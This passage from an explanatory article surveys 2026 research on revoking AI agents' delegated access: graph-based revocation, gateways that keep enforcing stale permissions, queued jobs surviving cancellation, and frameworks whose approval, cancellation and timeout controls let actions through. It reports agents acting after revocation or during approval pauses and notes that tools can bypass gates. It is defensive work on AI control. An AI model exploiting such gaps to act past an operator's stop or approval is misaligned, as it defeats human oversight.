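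The first of *VERA*'s two small examples matches the company with the billing agent. The company authorizes the billing agent and the support agent, and both delegate access to the coding agent, which passes it on to a test agent. The operators then withdraw the billing agent's delegation. The coding agent and the test agent still have a path to access through the support agent, so the formula gives an empty set, meaning no agent should lose access. A tree-wide cut, which revokes the coding agent and every agent below it, would wrongly stop both.

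In the second example there is no support agent, and the test agent belongs to a contractor. The only path runs from the company through the billing agent and the coding agent to the test agent. Withdrawing the billing agent's delegation should now cut off the other two. But if the company's revocation system follows delegations only among the company's own agents, it revokes the coding agent and leaves the test agent active.

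A system can apply the formula correctly to each withdrawal and still get the wrong result. Suppose that in the first example the operators withdraw both delegations to the coding agent at once, and the system checks each withdrawal against the original graph. When it checks the billing agent's delegation, the coding agent still has a path through the support agent. When it checks the support agent's delegation, the coding agent still has a path through the billing agent. Both calculations give an empty set, so the system revokes no agents, although the coding agent has no path left.

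To avoid this, the system has to remove both arrows before it looks for paths, or at least remove the first before it considers the second. In a test of 39,991 sets of withdrawals on random graphs, handling each withdrawal separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. The test selected agents with several incoming delegations, so the error is probably rarer in practice. But operators are likely to withdraw several delegations at once during an incident.

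### What the VERA experiment measured

The main experiment used LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent workflows. The researchers took 25 combinations of workflow and input, including 18 variations on customer support, and ran each 20 times. They turned the 500 traces, or recordings of what the agents did, into signed records of delegation. Then they replayed 1,960 withdrawals, each of a single delegation, and compared several ways of deciding which agents to cut off.

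| Method | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| *VERA*'s formula | 100% | None |
| Tree-wide cut | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases where it still had another path |
| Cut within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed somebody in all 880 cases that crossed into another organisation |

A result counted as right when it matched the formula, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. The 20 runs of each combination were deterministic repeats, so the 320 shared-agent cases probably amount to 16 different ones. The experiment is more useful for showing that a real framework can supply the necessary records, and that simpler cuts go wrong whenever agents share helpers.

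Sharing may well be common. The researchers also examined 47 workflow graphs from 28 applications that other people had built with LangGraph, and 31 of the graphs had at least one point with several incoming arrows. However, those arrows show the order of steps, not who granted access to whom.

The calculation took about two thousandths of a second for 2,000 agents, and checking the signatures took under half a second. Most of the work is in keeping the records. Whoever operates the delegating agent signs each delegation, and whoever operates the receiving agent signs a full list of the delegations it has accepted. Without that list, somebody could hide the support agent's delegation and get the coding agent cut off by mistake. The participating organisations also sign a roster of every agent that has a path from a root, which is more or less an access list. So *VERA* depends on review data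 as much as Gligor's graph did in 1979, but organisations can check it without sharing a database.

The formula assumes that any one surviving path is enough for an agent to keep its access. Suppose company policy lets an agent send large refunds only if both the billing agent and the support agent have authorized it. If one of them withdraws, the agent should lose that power, but under the formula it would keep it because the other path remains. Policies like this need a different formula. The graph also contains only recorded delegations, so it would have had no arrow for the 14 user tokens that OpenAI's agents found. *VERA* works out who should lose access but doesn't deliver the revocation to the systems that have to enforce it.

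### Why a plain access list isn't enough

A shorter record, such as a list of who has access now, isn't enough to cut off exactly what an agent has delegated. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves this by comparing pairs of histories that lead to the same current permissions.

In the simplest case, an organisation grants access to one agent, which grants it to a second agent that has scheduled a data export. In another version, the organisation has also granted the second agent access directly. The access list is the same in both versions. If the organisation revokes its grant to the first agent, the export must stop in the first version but may go ahead in the second. An operator with only the access list can't tell whether to stop the export.

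The proof extends this to any number of agents. Suppose 50 agents form a chain in which the organisation authorizes the first and each agent authorizes the next. The organisation and the agents may also grant access directly to agents further along the chain. These extra grants don't change who has access, because the chain already reaches every agent. But each one could determine whether an agent keeps its access after the operators revoke the other grants to that agent. N agents allow N(N − 1)/2 possible extra grants, so an exact system for 50 agents has to store 1,225 yes-or-no facts that aren't in the access list.

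That is only about 150 bytes. Even for 10,000 agents, a complete record of who granted a given right to whom would fit in 12.5 megabytes. The difficulty is therefore getting every agent and organisation to report each grant, not storing the record.

Operators shouldn't rely on agents to keep track of which permissions still apply. Choi and colleagues gave four AI models short extracts from a history of grants and asked whether an action was still allowed. Each of the 16 questions came in two versions with opposite answers. With the extracts alone, no model got both versions right for more than 2 questions. When the models also received the correct decision from a trusted permission system, each got both versions right for 15 or 16 questions.

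Agents that change their own software make the record harder to keep. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a copy of an agent that is offline when the operators revoke its ancestor and that may later come back and present a grant it had stored. An agent restored from an earlier version could do the same. Their system gives every new or restored version a fresh number and checks that version's ancestry before each protected action.

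### A revocation that arrives but changes nothing

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), two of whom had worked on *VERA*, studied how revocations are delivered. They tested a setup in which agents reach their tools through gateways. Each gateway keeps its own copy of the permissions, so a revocation has no effect there until the gateway updates its copy.

The researchers used 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways and two receivers. Each receiver was meant to pass revocations on to four of the gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways, then revoked an agent's access. The receiver confirmed that it had the order and stored it, so the sender saw a success. But its four gateways kept allowing requests, and 112 of 225 test calls went through in every one of the 30 rounds. A repeat on newly set-up machines gave identical numbers.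 (The share is close to half because the researchers had assigned 112 of the calls to those gateways, so it doesn't indicate how often such faults occur.)

The next experiment used a live agent running GPT-4.1 mini on file and database tasks, and revoked its access after its first use of a tool. When the revocation order reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls, all of which failed. When the order stopped at the receiver, the agent made 344 more calls, all of which got through and which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The agent did this damage even though it completed only 4 of 60 runs correctly.

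Liu and colleagues divide revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender queues it.
3. The receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway enforces it and returns a receipt.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

They count a revocation as complete only when there is evidence for the last two stages as well as the first. Operators therefore need a list of all their gateways, because they can't collect a receipt from one they have forgotten. This list is much easier to keep than a list of everyone who holds access.

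A missing receipt is ambiguous too, because it doesn't prove that the order failed to arrive, as Abak (2026) points out in *Evidence Requirements for Agent Control Delivery and Outcome Reconciliation*, an informational draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. Operators still have reason to find out quickly whether the order arrived. According to Parakhin (2026) in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, a sixty-second revocation delay hardly matters with a human user but gives an agent time for about 6,000 unauthorized calls.

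### The job that is already in the queue

Even if every gateway enforces the revocation, work that the agent handed over earlier may continue. Suppose the billing agent queues a refund for six o'clock. At five, the operators successfully cancel the agent's task, revoke its token and confirm that its process has exited. The refund still goes out at six.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* explains why none of these steps is enough:

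- The cancellation message means only that the task system has accepted the request. It may not cover jobs that the task created elsewhere.
- Revoking the token blocks new requests that use it. The queue has already accepted the refund and may not check the token again before sending it.
- The exit shows that one process has ended, but a different process sends the refunds.

The operators could shut down the worker process that sends refunds, but it may also be sending refunds for the support agent. If they leave it running, it may finish the billing agent's refund using authority it got from the support agent. *VERA*'s formula doesn't help here because it determines only which agents keep their access, not which of their unfinished jobs may continue.

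The paper's remedy aims for what it calls root-scoped quiescence. This means that one source of authority can't cause any new protected action, even though the rest of the system is still working. The process has three main parts:

1. **The cut.** A central ledger keeps a version number for each root's authority. The operators retire the current version, after which nobody can issue or delegate new access under it. The ledger also fixes the list of systems and undelivered messages that the shutdown has to account for.
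2. **The fences.** Each system that can carry out a protected action, such as the payment service, starts refusing any action that relies on the retired version. Fences go up at different times in different systems.
3. **The accounting.** Each system reports what it accepted before its fence went up. Every message between systems must also have a matching record that somebody accepted or rejected it, or that it expired. Otherwise, two systems could both correctly report an empty queue while a refund was on its way from one to the other.

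The worker can finish one of the billing agent's jobs only if the system authorizes that exact job again under another root.

The procedure has three outcomes. "Quiescent" means that all the fences are up and the records account for everything. "Not quiescent" means there is a known problem, such as a job that can still act. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing, perhaps because a bank offers no way to install a fence or check its queue. The system never changes "indeterminate" to "quiescent" just because time has passed. This is sensible because an operator who sees "indeterminate" knows to call the bank.

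### Which runs accepted a late action

The researchers tested a working version on 17 cases, and all ended as expected. In the most informative cases, a worker process had scheduled an action before the operator intervened. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| What the operator did | Runs | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted in both |
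| Cancelled the task and made the cut, without a fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled the task, made the cut and put up a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| Made the cut, put up a fence and reloaded the ledger | 1 | Rejected |
| Made the cut and put up a fence while another process held outdated records | 1 | Rejected |

The fence made the difference. The cut stopped new delegation, but it didn't affect an action that the worker had already scheduled.

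Another run reached "quiescent" even though the system had accepted two actions under the retired authority, one before the cut and the other between the cut and the fence. The paper treats irreversible effects from before the fence as historical facts, which the system has to account for but doesn't try to undo. "Quiescent" therefore means that no more actions under the retired authority will follow, although some may have happened after the operator gave the order.

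Everything ran on local software. The "actions" were ledger entries, and no bank or other outside service took part. The 17 results show that the software follows its own rules, but not that real services would install the fences. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) recommends a similar approach for individual services, which would block new uses of the revoked authority and clear work already in progress before declaring that the authority has ended.

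### Stop controls that don't stop

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), which the quiescence paper cites, tested the controls that many operators would try first. It covered six frameworks, the software that connects an agent's model to its tools: LangGraph in Python and in JavaScript, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. An operator would reasonably expect that no controlled action takes effect while a run is waiting for approval, or after it has timed out or the operator has cancelled it. None of the six frameworks fully met that expectation.

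| Control | What went wrong | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An action took effect while the run was waiting for a person's decision | All five frameworks that ask for approval beforehand |
| Cancellation | An action took effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled | All six, depending on how the tool ran |
| Timeout | An action took effect after the framework reported a timeout | Three |
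| Resuming after approval | An earlier action ran a second time | Both versions of LangGraph |

Whether cancelling worked depended on how the tool ran, which few operators would know about. In three of the Python frameworks, cancelling worked if the tool ran in the same thread as the agent and regularly handed back control. If the same tool ran in a separate thread, it continued to the end despite the cancellation. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, cancelling failed even in the first case.

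Khan also ran four AI models on three tasks in LangGraph, 1,200 runs in all. In 215 of them, the model requested a sensitive action in the same turn as a harmless one, and the sensitive action took effect during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these and DeepSeek for none. A faster human reviewer couldn't have prevented these actions, because each one finished before the framework let anyone reject it.

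Approval, not cancellation, failed in these 215 runs, and Khan chose tasks that tended to produce the problem. Two models never combined a sensitive action with a harmless one in this way on a set of retail and airline tasks that other researchers had written. Public bug reports offer some evidence from ordinary use. Khan found 13 that clearly described failures of these controls, two of them about cancellation. In one, part of a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after the run had timed out or the user had cancelled it.

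Khan's solution is to make every action pass through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds each action until a person approves it, and refuses it if the operator has cancelled the run. With the gate in place, no action got through early in any of the 1,200 runs. The gate does much the same job as a fence and has the same weakness, since a tool with another route to the outside world can bypass it.

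### Cutting without a record

An operator with no record of an agent's delegations can still cut off all its helpers without sending them an order. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes one way to do this. The parent agent regularly issues a signed message, called a heartbeat, and a helper's credentials work only with a recent one. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, so its helpers soon lose access, followed by any helpers of their own.

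With the recommended ten-second heartbeat, the helpers lose access within 40 seconds, while an ordinary OAuth token might work for another hour. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all lost access within the predicted time.

The design arranges agents in a tree, with one parent each. If the billing and support agents both need the same helper, revoking the billing agent would therefore stop the helper too, unless it held separate credentials from each. A network fault that delays the heartbeats looks the same as a revocation, so it stops agents that have done nothing wrong. A thief who copies the parent's signing key can keep producing heartbeats, so the operators have to tell every system to reject that key.

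The better an operator's records are, the less legitimate work the operator has to stop when cutting off agents. An operator who doesn't know about the support agent's delegation can spare the coding agent only by luck. An operator who knows only about the company's own agents has to either leave the contractor's agent running or ask the contractor to shut down everything.

### How close a forwarder comes

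A forwarder, which relays requests until its owner switches it off, comes close to an exact cut without a central record. If every delegation in *VERA*'s examples is a separate forwarder, stopping the billing agent's forwarder in the first example leaves the coding agent with access through the support agent's. In the second example, it cuts off the contractor's agent. If the operators stop both of the coding agent's forwarders, that agent loses access even if the system handles the two orders separately.

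This works because the chain of forwarders is a record of who got access through whom. No single party holds the whole record, but every request has to follow the chain. If a gateway reuses an earlier answer instead of following the chain, the advantage disappears, as it did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

The result can differ from *VERA*'s formula further down the chain. Suppose the coding agent gave the test agent the forwarder it got from the billing agent. When the operators stop that forwarder, the test agent loses access, even though the coding agent still has another forwarder it could have shared. Somebody has to notice and give the test agent a new one.

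Santos-Grueiro's *Lingering Authority* (2026) tests a modern mechanism similar to the forwarder. A monitoring program gives a coding agent temporary handles that stop working when the part of the task that needed them is over. The monitor rejected all ten attempts to use an old handle, while an otherwise identical system without revocation allowed all ten. Ten attempts is a small test, and the monitor protects only tools that the agent has to reach through it.

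Like Alice in the price-file example, a forwarder's owner doesn't know everyone the cut affects, so innocent agents stay cut off until somebody complains. Stopping a forwarder also can't block access that came by another route, or recall a request that has passed through. If the six o'clock refund went through the forwarder at half past four, stopping the forwarder at five would leave the refund in the queue. To stop the refund, the payment service would need a fence, or the operators would have to see the refund in a log and cancel it before six.
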